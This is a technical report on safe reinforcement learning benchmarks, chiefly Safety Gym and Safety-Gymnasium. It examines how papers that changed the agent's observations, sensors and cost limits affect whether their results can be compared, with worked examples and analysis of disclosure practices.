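# Modified environments and the comparability of results in safe reinforcement learning

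## What does a safe reinforcement learning score measure?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In safe reinforcement learning, the program must also keep a separate measure of harm, called the cost, below a limit. Researchers mostly test their algorithms on benchmarks, which are published sets of simulated tasks, so that they can compare results across laboratories without rerunning each other's code. These comparisons work only if everyone runs the same task. Many papers keep a benchmark's name or code but change the input to the program, the way harm counts toward the cost, or the layout, timing or physics of the simulated world. This report calls such a task a modified environment, and calls the task exactly as released, in a stated version, the default environment. Whether scores from the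 two can be compared depends first on what a score measures.

### A robot among hazards

In the Goal task from Safety Gym, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2019, a small robot moves about a flat arena and has to reach a marked circle. The program that controls the robot is the agent. At every step the agent receives an observation, a list of numbers from the robot's sensors, and returns an action, which sets how hard the robot drives and turns. The rule that maps observations to actions is the agent's policy, written π, and training adjusts this rule. The observation contains much less information than the full state of the simulated world, which includes the exact position and speed of every object in the arena.

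After each action, the simulator computes a reward, a number that rates the step. Safety-Gymnasium took its *Goal* task from an earlier suite, Safety Gym. Its documentation gives the reward formula as (D_last − D_now)β, where D_last and D_now are the robot's distances from the goal before and after the step and β is a weight. The robot also earns a bonus each time it enters the goal, which then moves to a new place while the rest of the layout stays the same. The episode ends after 1,000 steps, and the next one starts in a new layout. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode.

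In *engine.py*, the source file that builds Safety Gym's environments, the weight on progress towards the goal and the bonus for reaching it both default to 1, and the goal has a radius of 0.3 metres. A goal whose centre is 1.5 metres away is worth about 2.2 points, 1.2 for the approach and 1 for the arrival. A detour does not reduce the 1.2, because steps away from the goal and steps back towards it cancel out, but it leaves time for fewer goals in the episode.

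Level 1 of the task adds eight hazards, which are circles on the ground that the robot can drive through but that count as dangerous. Each step inside a hazard adds 1 to the cost, which the simulator reports separately from the reward. The arena also contains a vase, but hitting it adds no cost. Since the shortest way to the next goal often crosses a hazard, an agent trained only to maximize reward tends to drive through it.

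### The constrained problem

The usual formal model of such a task is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It consists of the possible states and actions, the probabilities that govern how one state follows another, a reward function, one or more cost functions, and a limit for each cost. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduced Safety Gym, fold all the costs of a task into one and pose the problem as follows:

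maximise J_r(π) = E[r_0 + r_1 + … + r_T]

subject to J_c(π) = E[c_0 + c_1 + … + c_T] ≤ d

Here r_t and c_t are the reward and cost at step t, T is the last step of the episode, and E stands for the average over the episodes that the policy π produces. J_r(π) is the expected return, J_c(π) is the expected cost per episode, and d is the cost limit. In their experiments d is 25, which on the Goal task lets the robot spend 2.5% of its 1,000 steps inside hazards. The constraint applies only to the average, so a policy that incurs no cost in nine episodes and 200 in the tenth satisfies it with an average of 20.

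Some definitions also discount the cost by multiplying the cost at step t by γ^t, with γ a little below 1, so that later harm counts for less. The benchmark *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) states its constraint in this discounted form but checks the finished policies against the plain sum. A cost of 25 spread evenly over 1,000 steps shrinks to about 2.5 when γ is 0.99, so "a cost limit of 25" is ambiguous unless the paper states whether the limit applies to the discounted or the plain sum.

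A designer could avoid constraints by subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward for each unsafe step, but the right penalty is hard to choose. OpenAI's announcement of the *Safety Gym* benchmark (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. If the trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable, and nobody can tell in advance which fine will lead to an acceptable number of collisions. With a constraint, the designer sets the acceptable collision rate and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets it. Lagrangian methods do this by adding the cost to the objective with a weight that rises while the policy exceeds the limit.

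The result of a test is therefore a pair of numbers, return and cost, and how to interpret them depends on the cost limit. Suppose policy A drives straight at every goal and averages a return of 26 and a cost of 60, while policy B goes around most of the hazards and averages a return of 20 and a cost of 20. A is better on return alone, but only B is a valid solution under a cost limit of 25, and neither is valid under a limit of 10.

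The choice of benchmark does not determine the cost limit. Ray and colleagues deliberately left the limit out of the environments for the system's human designer to set, and used 25 in their own experiments. Tomilin and colleagues also use 25. *SB-TRPO* (2025) uses 0 for every baseline, meaning every existing algorithm that it compares with the new one. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026), which concerns agents that learn from recorded data, uses 10 on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Policy B, with its cost of 20, would count as safe in the first two papers and unsafe in the other two. The offline paper also divides each cost by the limit before reporting it, so B's cost would appear there as 2.0, which a reader who missed the division could mistake for a cost close to zero.

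### What Safety Gym contains

Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym because the field had no standard tasks. They said that papers used different environments and evaluation procedures, which made it hard to compare methods or identify the promising ones. Safety Gym has 18 environments with constraints and 9 without. The 9 without constraints are for checking that an agent can do the task.

The suite combines three robots with three tasks. Point slides and turns on a plane, Car has two independently driven wheels, and Doggo walks on four legs. Besides Goal, the tasks are Button, where the robot must press the highlighted button out of several, and Push, where it must move a box into the goal. Level 0 has no dangers, level 1 has some and level 2 has many. Depending on the environment, the robot has to avoid hazards, fragile vases, rigid pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins.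 By default, the cost of a step is 1 if one or more unsafe things happened and 0 otherwise. The simulator draws a new random layout for every episode, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a route.

The agent gets most of its information about its surroundings from a sensor called pseudo-lidar. The code divides the full circle around the robot into equal bins and uses the positions of all objects of one kind to give each bin a value for the nearest object in that direction. An empty bin reads 0. The *Safety Gymnasium Environment* documentation from OmniSafe, a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, gives readings of 0.1 for an object at 90% of the maximum range and 0.9 for one at 10%. Each bin adds a small signal to its neighbours so that readings do not jump when an object crosses between bins. The toolkit also has a natural lidar, which imitates the laser beams of real lidar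 by casting rays until they strike a surface, so its readings carry information about the shapes of objects as well. Ray and colleagues made pseudo-lidar the default because it is better behaved for some types of object.

Safety-Gymnasium lists three such sensors for Goal levels 1 and 2, one each for the goal, the hazards and the vases. Each sensor has a maximum range of 3 metres and 16 bins of 22.5 degrees, so the three together produce 48 numbers. If two hazards lie in the same bin, only the nearer one registers. The robot's own sensors add readings of acceleration, speed, rotation and magnetic field.

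The construction kit's default settings differ from those of the benchmark tasks. In *engine.py* a lidar has 10 bins and no maximum range (the reading fades exponentially with distance), and all sensors for objects are off until the user turns them on. So "default" in Safety Gym can mean either the settings of a benchmark task or the settings that a new task inherits when its author specifies nothing. Sensors with the same name can also return different values in different suites. Natural lidar in Safety Gym returns e^(−distance), while in Safety-Gymnasium it returns the distance itself, or −1 if the ray hits nothing.

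The construction kit is half of the toolkit, and OpenAI meant people to use it. A user passes a list of settings to the engine and gets back an environment with the chosen robot, task, objects, sensors and costs. The toolkit's README file, in the copy at Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, gives an example with a car, a box, four hazards and four vases. It also includes cautions that adding an obstacle to the arena activates neither the sensor for it nor the cost of touching it, so one missing setting can leave hazards invisible to the agent or free of cost. The sample code then registers a custom task under the name "SafexpTestEnvironment-v0", with the same prefix and the same kind of version suffix as the official "Safexp-PointGoal1-v0". The toolkit supports customisation, so a paper that changes the environment has broken no rule of the benchmark. The problem arises when the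 paper compares the resulting score with one from the official task.

### Three metrics

Ray and colleagues recommend that every paper report three quantities: the return of the final policy, whether the final policy satisfies the constraint, and the cost rate, which is the sum of all costs during training divided by the number of training steps. They include the cost rate because a robot that learns in the real world can do damage while it learns. With a cost limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode, a run that averages exactly the limit has a cost rate of 0.025. Over the 10 million steps that the Point and Car robots trained for, this still amounts to 250,000 unsafe steps.

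They concede that the measure has faults. A run whose cost varies widely can have the same rate as a steady one, and an unsafe start has little effect on the rate of a very long run. Current work sometimes gives the third metric less prominence. Tomilin and colleagues, for example, base their main comparison on final return and final cost, and report violations during training in an appendix.

Ray and colleagues rank every agent that breaks the cost limit below every agent that keeps it. Of two agents that keep it, one dominates if it is better on return or cost rate and no worse on the other. Their results show how much the ranking depends on this rule. PPO and TRPO are standard algorithms that ignore cost, and each also has a Lagrangian version. CPO (constrained policy optimisation) is designed to enforce the limit at every update. The figures are averages over the 18 environments, given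 as fractions of PPO's result.

| Algorithm | Final return | Final cost above the limit | Cost rate in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

The three methods with the highest returns all exceed the cost limit by a wide margin, so the two Lagrangian methods rank highest once cost is considered, even though their returns are the lowest. Neither Lagrangian method dominates the other, since TRPO-Lagrangian has the higher return and PPO-Lagrangian the lower cost rate. A table that showed only return would put TRPO first and make CPO look like a reasonable compromise. Methods still commonly earn high returns while breaking the cost limit. In *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*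 (2025), two baselines on the Goal and Button tasks earn better returns than their rivals but never find a policy within the limit of 25.

Cost without return misleads just as badly, because a robot that stands still rarely hits anything. On the Doggo environments PPO-Lagrangian came close to satisfying the constraint with a return of 0.0. A driving experiment in *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) gives a subtler case. On the hardest setting the new method cut the rate of catastrophes from 31.6% to 19.4%, which looks like a clear gain in safety. But 28.6% of its episodes combined zero cost with a very low return, against 5.2% for the baseline, and the paper's own conclusion is that passive behaviour may explain part of the difference. (It also cites a correlation of −0.995 between return and cost, but a negative sign means that the low-cost runs earned more, so the passive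 episodes are the better evidence.)

### When two scores are comparable

J_r(π) and J_c(π) are averages over episodes, so they change with anything that changes the episodes. The reward, cost, dynamics and horizon (the length of an episode) determine what the two averages measure. The observation and action determine which policies are possible, because a policy maps observations to actions. The limit rules out some of those policies, and the training budget restricts how long an algorithm can search the rest. The evaluation procedure affects how close the published averages are to the true ones.

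Some mismatches matter more than others. Horizon Robotics' *Source code for alf.environments.suite_safety_gym* (2020), a program that loads the Safety Gym tasks into another library, stops episodes after 999 steps instead of 1,000, which can hardly change a score. Differences in training length matter more. Tomilin and colleagues train the Point robot on their version of Goal for 500 million steps, fifty times as long as Ray and colleagues trained theirs.

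The choice of environments to average over also has a large effect. Ray and colleagues suggest using six of the 18 environments to save computing time. On those six, TRPO-Lagrangian's return is 0.565 of PPO's, compared with 0.331 on all 18. Results also vary by chance, because training runs of the same algorithm differ with the seed, the number that fixes a run's randomness. Tomilin and colleagues found that their confidence intervals narrowed quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that. They settled on ten, while the 2019 results used three.

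Two scores are comparable only if the following are equal. The last column gives the values for Safety Gym and the 2019 experiments.

| Condition | What has to match | Safety Gym, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Sensors, bins, range, and any processing before the policy | Pseudo-lidar for each kind of object, plus the robot's own sensors |
| Action | The robot's controls and their scale | Continuous, from −1 to 1 |
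| Dynamics | Physics, simulator steps per action, and the number, size and placement of objects | MuJoCo physics simulator, 10 simulator steps per action by default, new random layout every episode |
| Reward | Formula and weights | Progress towards the target, plus a bonus for success |
| Cost | Which events count, and how several in one step add up | 1 for any unsafe step, otherwise 0 |
| Cost limit | The value and the sum it applies to | 25 per episode, undiscounted |
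| Horizon | Steps per episode | 1,000 |
| Training budget | Steps of experience | 10 million for Point and Car, 100 million for Doggo |
| Evaluation procedure | Environments, seeds, episodes, and the stage of training that the figures describe | 18 environments, three seeds each, figures from the end of training plus the cost rate over all of it |

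## How have papers changed what the agent observes?

On level 1 of the Goal task, the Point robot receives 60 numbers at every step by default: the 48 pseudo-lidar readings and three each from its accelerometer, velocimeter, gyroscope and magnetometer. Four papers from 2020 to 2023 replaced some or all of these numbers but kept the benchmark's task names. Three of them introduced model-based methods, which learn to predict the environment, and changed the observation mostly to make it easier to predict. The fourth paper gave the robot a sharper lidar because it aimed for far fewer collisions than Safety Gym's usual limit allows.

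### Coordinates instead of lidar readings

*Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) trained robots that plan ahead. At every step the algorithm samples 500 sequences of eight actions. An ensemble of neural networks predicts the observations that would follow from each sequence, and a classifier labels every predicted observation safe or unsafe. The algorithm discards a sequence if any network's predictions include an unsafe observation, shifts its sampling towards the 12 remaining sequences with the most reward, and repeats the search up to eight times. The robot then carries out the first action of the best sequence and plans again. The safety check relies entirely on predicted observations, so an error in the first prediction can grow over the next seven.

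Liu and colleagues say in their appendix that they replaced the pseudo-lidar readings with the relative coordinates of the objects around the robot because this form is "more friendly to dynamics model learning". They also dropped some sensor channels that they considered noisy or unstable, such as the vertical axis of the accelerometer.

Simple geometry supports them. Suppose an object lies x metres ahead of the robot and y metres to its left. If the robot drives d metres forward and then turns left by an angle θ, the object's new coordinates are

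x′ = (x − d) cos θ + y sin θ

y′ = −(x − d) sin θ + y cos θ

The same two equations hold for every stationary object, so a network that has learned them for one hazard does not need to relearn them for the others. Pseudo-lidar has no such rule, because one hazard can hide another in the same bin. When that happens, a model cannot predict from the current reading what the bin will show after the robot passes the nearer hazard.

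The change also makes the problem easier than the one Liu and colleagues set out to solve. Their introduction uses the Goal task as an example of a constraint that is hard to write as a formula, because the robot perceives the world through sensors such as lidar. With relative coordinates x and y, the formula is short. The robot is inside a hazard when √(x² + y²) is no larger than the hazard's radius. Their algorithm does not use this formula and still learns from examples which observations are unsafe, but the examples now contain the two numbers that determine whether the robot is inside a hazard.

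Liu and colleagues argue that their experiments remain relevant to real robots because the observations come directly from sensor information. A real robot would need a perception system to turn its sensor data into coordinates, and that system would make mistakes. Pseudo-lidar is artificial too, but it gives the agent less information about the simulator's state.

The main text of the paper describes the tasks, obstacles and baselines but not the new observation. The appendix does not list the final set of values in the observation. It refers to the coordinates of the "perceived objects", which leaves open whether the observation includes objects beyond the default sensor's range.

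Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, kept lidar for the obstacles and used coordinates only for the goal. Their method, LOOP, also plans a few steps ahead with learned models, and adds an estimate of the reward that will follow the planned steps. In the Safety Gym tasks, the agent observes 26 numbers: velocimeter, magnetometer and gyroscope readings, lidar readings for the obstacles, and the goal's location. They give no reason for the change. Their networks predict how each number will differ at the next step, so a shorter and smoother observation would help for much the same reason as it helped Liu and colleagues, but this is a guess.

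The parts do not add up to 26 at their default sizes. Separate 16-bin lidars for hazards and vases would alone take up 32 numbers, so the robot must have had fewer bins or only one obstacle lidar. One 16-bin lidar and three three-axis sensors take up 25, leaving one number for the goal's location, which needs two on a flat surface. Sikchi and colleagues therefore probably made another change, such as dropping a sensor axis, and a reader who wants to reproduce the observation would have to guess it or find it in the code.

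The same appendix has an example of clearer labelling. Sikchi and colleagues narrowed the range of goals in Pen-v1, a manipulation task they used for a test outside safe reinforcement learning, and renamed the result PenGoal-v1. But they kept the names PointGoal1 and CarGoal1 for the Safety Gym tasks with the new observation. The main text's safety section refers readers to the appendix for details of the environments but does not say that the observation differs from the default.

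### A sharper lidar

The fourth paper, *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy* (Yu, Xu and Zhang, 2022), enlarged the observation. It splits the agent into two policies. The first proposes an action that should earn a high reward, and the second, the safety editor, adjusts that action to avoid violations. The method is model-free, meaning it does not learn to predict the environment, so making prediction easier was not a reason to change the sensors.

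Yu and colleagues allow one violation per 2,000 steps on average, a fiftieth of the rate that Ray and colleagues allowed in the original Safety Gym experiments. Yu and colleagues considered the default sensor too coarse for this stricter limit, so they made two changes to it.

The first change was to increase the number of bins from 16 to 64, which narrows each bin from 22.5 degrees to about 5.6. At 2 metres, this shrinks the arc each bin covers from about 79 centimetres to about 20. Yu and colleagues argue that a robot with blind spots cannot reasonably learn to avoid all contact, however good its algorithm is.

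They also replaced pseudo-lidar, which detects only an object's centre, with natural lidar. This matters for vases because they are cubes. Seen from above, a cube's corner is about 1.4 times as far from the centre as the middle of a side is, so a robot that observes only the centre cannot tell exactly how close it may drive. With both changes, the observation of the Point robot on the Goal task grows from 60 numbers to 204, of which 192 come from the three lidars.

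Yu and colleagues describe all these changes in the main text, alongside the tasks, and give a reason for each. An appendix lists the observation length for each robot and task, and they published the code for their customised Safety Gym. Of the four papers, theirs has the easiest observations to reproduce.

They describe the change more fully than they support it with evidence. They report that rich shape information was necessary to meet such a strict target, but they publish no run with that target and the default sensor. Their experiments that vary parts of the method change how the second policy edits an action and how the algorithm measures the size of the edit, but not the sensor. The sharper lidar may well have been necessary, but the published results do not establish this, or whether the extra bins or the shape information contributed more.

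### From one paper's choice to a precedent

In *SafeDreamer*, Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023) built a method around a world model, a neural network that compresses each observation into an internal state and predicts how that state will change. They tested it on Safety-Gymnasium with two kinds of input, vectors of numbers and camera images, and modified both.

Huang and colleagues explain in an appendix that, for the vector observations, they modified the state representation to make it easier for the model to learn. They cite as precedents work by Liu and colleagues, Sikchi and colleagues, and Jayant and Bhatnagar, whose 2022 paper introduced MBPPO-Lag, a model-based Lagrangian method. They do not describe the modified vector or give its length. In the results, they label the two tasks "SafetyPointGoal1 (vector)" and "SafetyCarGoal1 (vector)", which a reader could easily take to mean the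 default observation.

The earlier papers differ from one another, so we can't tell from them what the vector contained. Liu and colleagues replaced lidar with coordinates for all kinds of objects, while Sikchi and colleagues kept lidar for the obstacles. Liu and colleagues also dropped at least the vertical axis of the accelerometer, and Sikchi and colleagues don't list the accelerometer at all. No single vector can match both, whatever Jayant and Bhatnagar used. "Following" these papers can therefore only mean that Huang and colleagues also changed the observation to suit their model.

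Sikchi and colleagues do not present their observation as a continuation of the earlier one either. They cite Liu and colleagues for how their planner handles safety, but they cite no source for the change when they describe the 26 numbers. Huang and colleagues grouped these separate decisions into what looks like an established practice.

Later papers explained their modified observations less fully. Liu and colleagues described their change in words and gave a reason for it. Sikchi and colleagues gave a description and a length but no reason. Huang and colleagues gave a reason and cited three papers, but they didn't describe the change. An author who follows SafeDreamer can therefore cite four papers in support of a modified observation, but can't learn from SafeDreamer's text what to put in it. The code would show this, and Huang and colleagues did publish it, along with more than 80 trained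 models.

More recent work still cites these papers. For instance, *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) cites both SafeDreamer and Jayant and Bhatnagar. A citation does not show that a paper adopted the modified observation, since authors also cite these works for their algorithms.

The missing description matters more in SafeDreamer than it would in many other papers, because on the vector tasks the algorithm does not use its separate cost model directly. Huang and colleagues instead estimate the cost from the observation that the world model reconstructs. If that observation contains the coordinates of the hazards, the estimate needs little more than the distance formula above. If it contains lidar readings, the estimate needs a different calculation, which has different errors. They also found that the cost on SafetyPointGoal1 did not fall when they removed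 the part of the training that teaches the model to reconstruct observations. This supports their general reason for wanting an observation that the model can learn well, but it does not show that the default vector would have been too hard to learn, since none of their published comparisons varies the vector.

For the image tasks, Huang and colleagues rearranged the cameras and used both a forward and a rear view. They acknowledge that this gives planning algorithms more information than the camera set-up of Ray and colleagues did. The robot can drive backwards, and the rear view shows hazards behind it that an agent with only a forward camera would have to remember.

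The precedent for using two views is the paper that introduced Safety-Gymnasium, and four of SafeDreamer's five authors also worked on that paper. The two views depart from Safety Gym, but they come from the developers of its successor. "The default cameras" could mean a different set-up in each suite. Huang and colleagues claim that SafeDreamer is, to their knowledge, the first algorithm to reach nearly zero cost on Safety-Gymnasium from images alone. That claim is about a robot with two views, but the abstract does not mention the second one.

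### Inputs that the algorithm computes for itself

A policy can also receive extra numbers although the environment has not changed. In Sauté RL, which Sootla and colleagues introduced in 2022, the agent keeps track of how much of its safety budget is left. Without discounting, the calculation is

b_0 = d

b_{t+1} = b_t − c_t

where d is the cost limit, c_t is the cost at step t, and b_t is the budget that remains before that step. With a limit of 25, a robot that has spent ten steps in hazards has 15 left. The algorithm adds this number to the observation, so the policy can take a short cut early in the episode and drive more carefully once the budget runs low. It also replaces the task's reward with a fixed bad one during training when the budget is gone. Huang and colleagues set this reward to −0.2 when they ran the method as a baseline.

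The budget requires no new sensor, because the environment already reports the cost of every step and the experimenter chooses the limit. Anyone can therefore run Sauté RL in the default environment by adding a few lines of code to the agent. This suggests that an additional input is part of the algorithm if the algorithm can compute it from the default observations, rewards and costs it has received and from its own past actions and settings. If the simulator has to supply further information, the environment has changed.

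Several other inputs pass the test because they give the agent no information that a default agent with a good memory would lack. Yu and colleagues give their policies the four most recent observations at once, so the agent can work out how things are moving. Their safety editor also receives the action the first policy proposed. SafeDreamer's internal state summarises past observations.

By this test, Liu and colleagues made two kinds of change. Dropping a noisy channel is part of the algorithm, because any agent can ignore a number it receives. Providing relative coordinates changes the environment, because the default lidar does not register a hazard behind a nearer one in the same bin, and no calculation on a single reading can recover it. An agent with memory could estimate the hidden hazard's position if it had seen the hazard earlier, but the coordinates include that position from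 the first step.

The goal's location is a less clear case. There is only one goal, so no other object can mask it in the goal's pseudo-lidar. Within the range of Safety-Gymnasium's sensor, an algorithm could convert the readings into approximate coordinates by itself. A reading of 0.6, for instance, means the goal is 1.2 metres away in the direction of its bin. Beyond that range the sensor reads 0, so coordinates would give the agent new information. Natural lidar and a rear camera clearly fail the test, since both supply information the default sensors never collected.

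A list of an agent's sensors can leave out some of the information it uses. One of the baselines in SafeDreamer, MPC:sim, plans with the simulator instead of a learned model. Before each action, it simulates up to 150 sequences of 15 steps to find out what would actually happen. Even with the same observations as the other agents, it would have far more information. Huang and colleagues label this baseline clearly.

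When an algorithm computes its own inputs, the paper still has to describe them so that other laboratories can reproduce the method. But the algorithm's scores are for the same task as those of an agent without these inputs, as long as the reported return uses the original reward.

### Disclosure and the default alternative

The table lists the changes that come from the environment or its sensors, with the place where a reader would find out about them.

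| Paper | Change to the observation | Reason given | Where disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Relative coordinates replace pseudo-lidar; some noisy channels dropped | Easier for the model to learn | Appendix |
| Sikchi and colleagues | 26 numbers, with lidar for obstacles and the goal's location | None | Appendix |
| Yu and colleagues | 64-bin natural lidar replaces 16-bin pseudo-lidar | Shape and precision needed for a strict limit | Main text, appendix and code |
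| Huang and colleagues, vectors | Modified representation, contents not described | Easier for the model to learn | Appendix, by citation |
| Huang and colleagues, images | Forward and rear cameras | More information for planning | Appendix |

All four papers disclose that something was changed, and nothing suggests that anyone meant to hide it. But three do so only in an appendix, and readers who compare results usually start from the main text and its charts.

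Researchers who prefer other sensors can still test their methods with the default ones. Besides their customised tasks, Yu and colleagues ran their safety editor on the unmodified PointGoal1 with four seeds and the usual limit of 0.025 violations per step. This let them compare the result with published figures from Ray and colleagues and from a 2020 paper by Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, who had improved the Lagrangian method. After 10 million steps, the safety editor had a return of about 27, against 23 for Stooke and colleagues' method, 17 for TRPO-Lagrangian and 13 for PPO-Lagrangian, and all four kept within the limit. Yu and colleagues describe these figures as rough, and one task is a small sample, but nobody had to rerun the older algorithms with a new sensor to make the comparison.

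These four papers cannot show how common modified observations are, because all four are already known to modify them. The newest dates from 2023, so how often papers from 2025 and 2026 change the observation is unknown. An estimate would need a sample of papers chosen without regard to their sensors. It would also need a check of the code as well as the text, since a paper like SafeDreamer describes its observation vector only in the code.

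## Why does a different observation produce a different score?

The observation affects an agent's score because it determines which policies the agent can follow and affects how quickly training finds a good one. Adding information can widen the choice of policies and never narrows it, but it can also slow training.

### Partial observability

A task is partially observable when the observation does not reveal the whole state. The formal model extends the constrained Markov decision process with a set of possible observations and an observation function, O(o | s′, a), which gives the probability that the agent receives observation o after action a leads to state s′.

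*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025), a safe reinforcement learning benchmark that runs on the engine of the video game Doom, uses this model. Its agents receive a first-person picture of 160 by 120 pixels with a 90-degree field of view, so two states that differ only in what stands behind the agent produce the same picture. A policy that uses only the current picture has to treat both states alike, even if stepping backwards is harmless in one and deadly in the other. An agent with memory does better if it has already looked behind itself.

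The Safety Gym tasks are partially observable too, since pseudo-lidar has a limited range and one hazard can hide another in the same bin. A paper that changes only the sensors replaces the observation function O and leaves the states, actions, physics, reward and cost as they were. The change is easy to overlook because a video of the arena would look the same before and after it.

### The best score that an observation allows

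Suppose a program can compute observation B from observation A, so that o_B = f(o_A) for some function f. Dropping a sensor is the simplest case, because f then just deletes some numbers. Let π_B be any policy for an agent that receives B. An agent that receives A can follow the policy

π_A(o_A) = π_B(f(o_A))

In other words, it converts its observation to B and then does whatever π_B would do. The two agents choose the same actions in the same states, so they produce the same episodes with the same probabilities, and their expected return and expected cost are equal. Every policy available under B is therefore available under A. If V_A(d) and V_B(d) are the highest expected returns that any policy can reach within a cost limit d, then

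V_B(d) ≤ V_A(d) for every d

The argument also covers noise, because if B is a copy of A with random errors, an agent that observes A can add such errors itself. It also applies to agents with memory, as long as both agents have the same memory.

Liu and colleagues, for example, used relative coordinates. A program can compute the pseudo-lidar bins from the coordinates of every object, as the simulator does, but it cannot recover the coordinates from the bins when one object hides another. The best policy with full coordinates is therefore at least as good as the best policy with the default pseudo-lidar, and may be better. If the observation includes the coordinates of only some objects, it may be impossible to compute either observation from the other, and then this argument cannot be used to tell which allows the better policy.

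The sharper natural lidar that Yu and colleagues used is not clearly better or worse than the default pseudo-lidar. Natural lidar measures the distance to an object's surface, while pseudo-lidar measures the distance to its centre. With one ray per bin, 64 rays are about 29 centimetres apart at a distance of 3 metres, so natural lidar can miss a narrow object between two rays. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), the paper that introduced the successor to Safety Gym, reports that the original natural lidar also could not detect low-lying objects. Hazards are flat circles on the ground, so an uncorrected natural lidar might carry less information about them than pseudo-lidar does. The robots that Yu and colleagues trained kept violations very low on tasks with hazards, so their customised sensor probably does detect them, but the term "natural lidar" in a paper is not enough to tell a reader what the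 agent received.

### A hundred gates

How much a better sensor raises the score depends on the cost limit. Consider an agent that meets 100 gates in each episode. Each gate has two lanes, and one of them, chosen at random, contains a hazard. Passing the gate through either lane earns a reward of 1, but hitting the hazard also incurs a cost of 1. The agent can instead wait until the gate is gone, for no reward and no cost.

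With an exact sensor, the agent always takes the clear lane and earns a return of 100 at a cost of 0. With a sensor that is right 80% of the time, an agent that follows the sensor at every gate still earns 100 but hits 20 hazards on average. This is within a cost limit of 25, so the worse sensor does not reduce the return under that limit.

At a limit of 2, the agent may pass only ten gates on average, because each one adds 0.2 to the expected cost. It must wait at the other 90, so its return falls to 10. An agent with the exact sensor still earns 100.

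For a sensor that is right with probability p, each pass adds 1 − p to the expected cost, and no policy can do better than that. The best return for p below 1 is therefore

V(d) = min(100, d / (1 − p))

The table gives this value for several sensors and limits.

| Sensor | Limit 25 | Limit 10 | Limit 2 | Limit 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Right 95% of the time | 100 | 100 | 40 | 0 |
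| Right 80% of the time | 100 | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| No sensor (right 50% of the time) | 50 | 20 | 4 | 0 |

The number of points a better sensor adds therefore depends on the limit. Replacing a sensor that is right 80% of the time with an exact one adds nothing at a limit of 25, 50 points at 10, and 90 points at 2. At a limit of 0, which some papers use, an agent whose sensor is right 99% of the time can still only wait. Real tasks are rarely this abrupt, because a robot can usually slow down or take a wider path instead of giving up a goal.

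Experiments that vary the limit show part of this pattern. In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15, 25 and 35. Tightening the limit from 25 to 15 lowered the return much more than loosening it to 35 raised the return. The agent with the 80% sensor would show the same asymmetry, earning 75, 100 and 100 at these limits.

For the best policies, lowering the cost limit from 25 to 15 loses at least as much return as raising it from 25 to 35 gains. Choosing between the best policy for 15 and the best policy for 35 with equal probability before each episode gives an average cost of at most 25 and an average return halfway between the two. The best return at 25 must be at least that high. The CRAX result suggests that trained policies behave similarly. Liu and colleagues also saw a dramatic drop in return when they gave CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian a small limit on level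 2 of the Goal task.

Both experiments varied the limit and kept the sensor fixed, so neither measured how limit and sensor interact. The closest thing to evidence is Yu and colleagues' remark that their strict target, equivalent to a cost of 0.5 in an episode of 1,000 steps, requires rich shape information. The gate example makes that plausible, since a small ambiguity in the sensor matters far more at a limit of 0.5 than at 25, where it matters little.

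Shape information may not be necessary to meet a strict limit, and it is more defensible to say that it raises the return an agent can reach under one. A robot that knows only where the centre of a vase is can treat the vase as a circle large enough to contain its corners and stay outside that circle. It would take longer and miss some narrow gaps, but it would not need to know which way the corners point. A robot that stands still among fixed obstacles meets almost any limit with any sensor.

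Testing that version would require running both sensors at both limits. Yu and colleagues ran only two of the four combinations: the sharp sensor with the strict limit and, on a single task, the default sensor with the usual limit. Their results do show that a sharp sensor alone is not enough to meet the strict limit. PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS, an algorithm that restricts how far each update may move the policy, missed it on all 12 Safety Gym tasks even with the same 64-bin lidar.

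### Why extra inputs can lower the score

V(d) describes the best policy that exists, and training usually finds a worse one. For a policy that keeps within the limit,

score = V(d) − shortfall

where the shortfall depends on the algorithm, its settings, the amount of training and the observation. If the shortfall grows by more than V(d) does, a more informative observation produces a lower score.

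A trained policy can score far below the best policy possible with the same observation. Tomilin and colleagues changed one training setting of PPO-Lagrangian, the clip value, which limits how far an update may change the policy. On level 1 of their Push task, lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the return from 25.3 to 81.2, while the cost stayed just under 25. The observation was the same in both runs, so the first policy's return was at least 55.9 points below the best possible with that observation. A reader who saw only the 25.3 might have blamed the sensors or the difficulty of the task.

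Extra inputs add to the shortfall because the learning program must learn from experience which ones matter. It starts with random weights on all of them, and in a limited sample some irrelevant inputs will rise and fall with the reward by chance, so it needs more experience to rule them out. In ordinary linear regression, the error from estimating the weights is roughly proportional to the number of inputs divided by the number of examples. By that rule, the 204 numbers that Yu and colleagues give the Point robot would require about 3.4 times as much data as the default 60 for the same error. Neural networks do not follow the rule exactly, and the additional lidar readings are useful, but extra inputs still tend to increase the amount of data needed.

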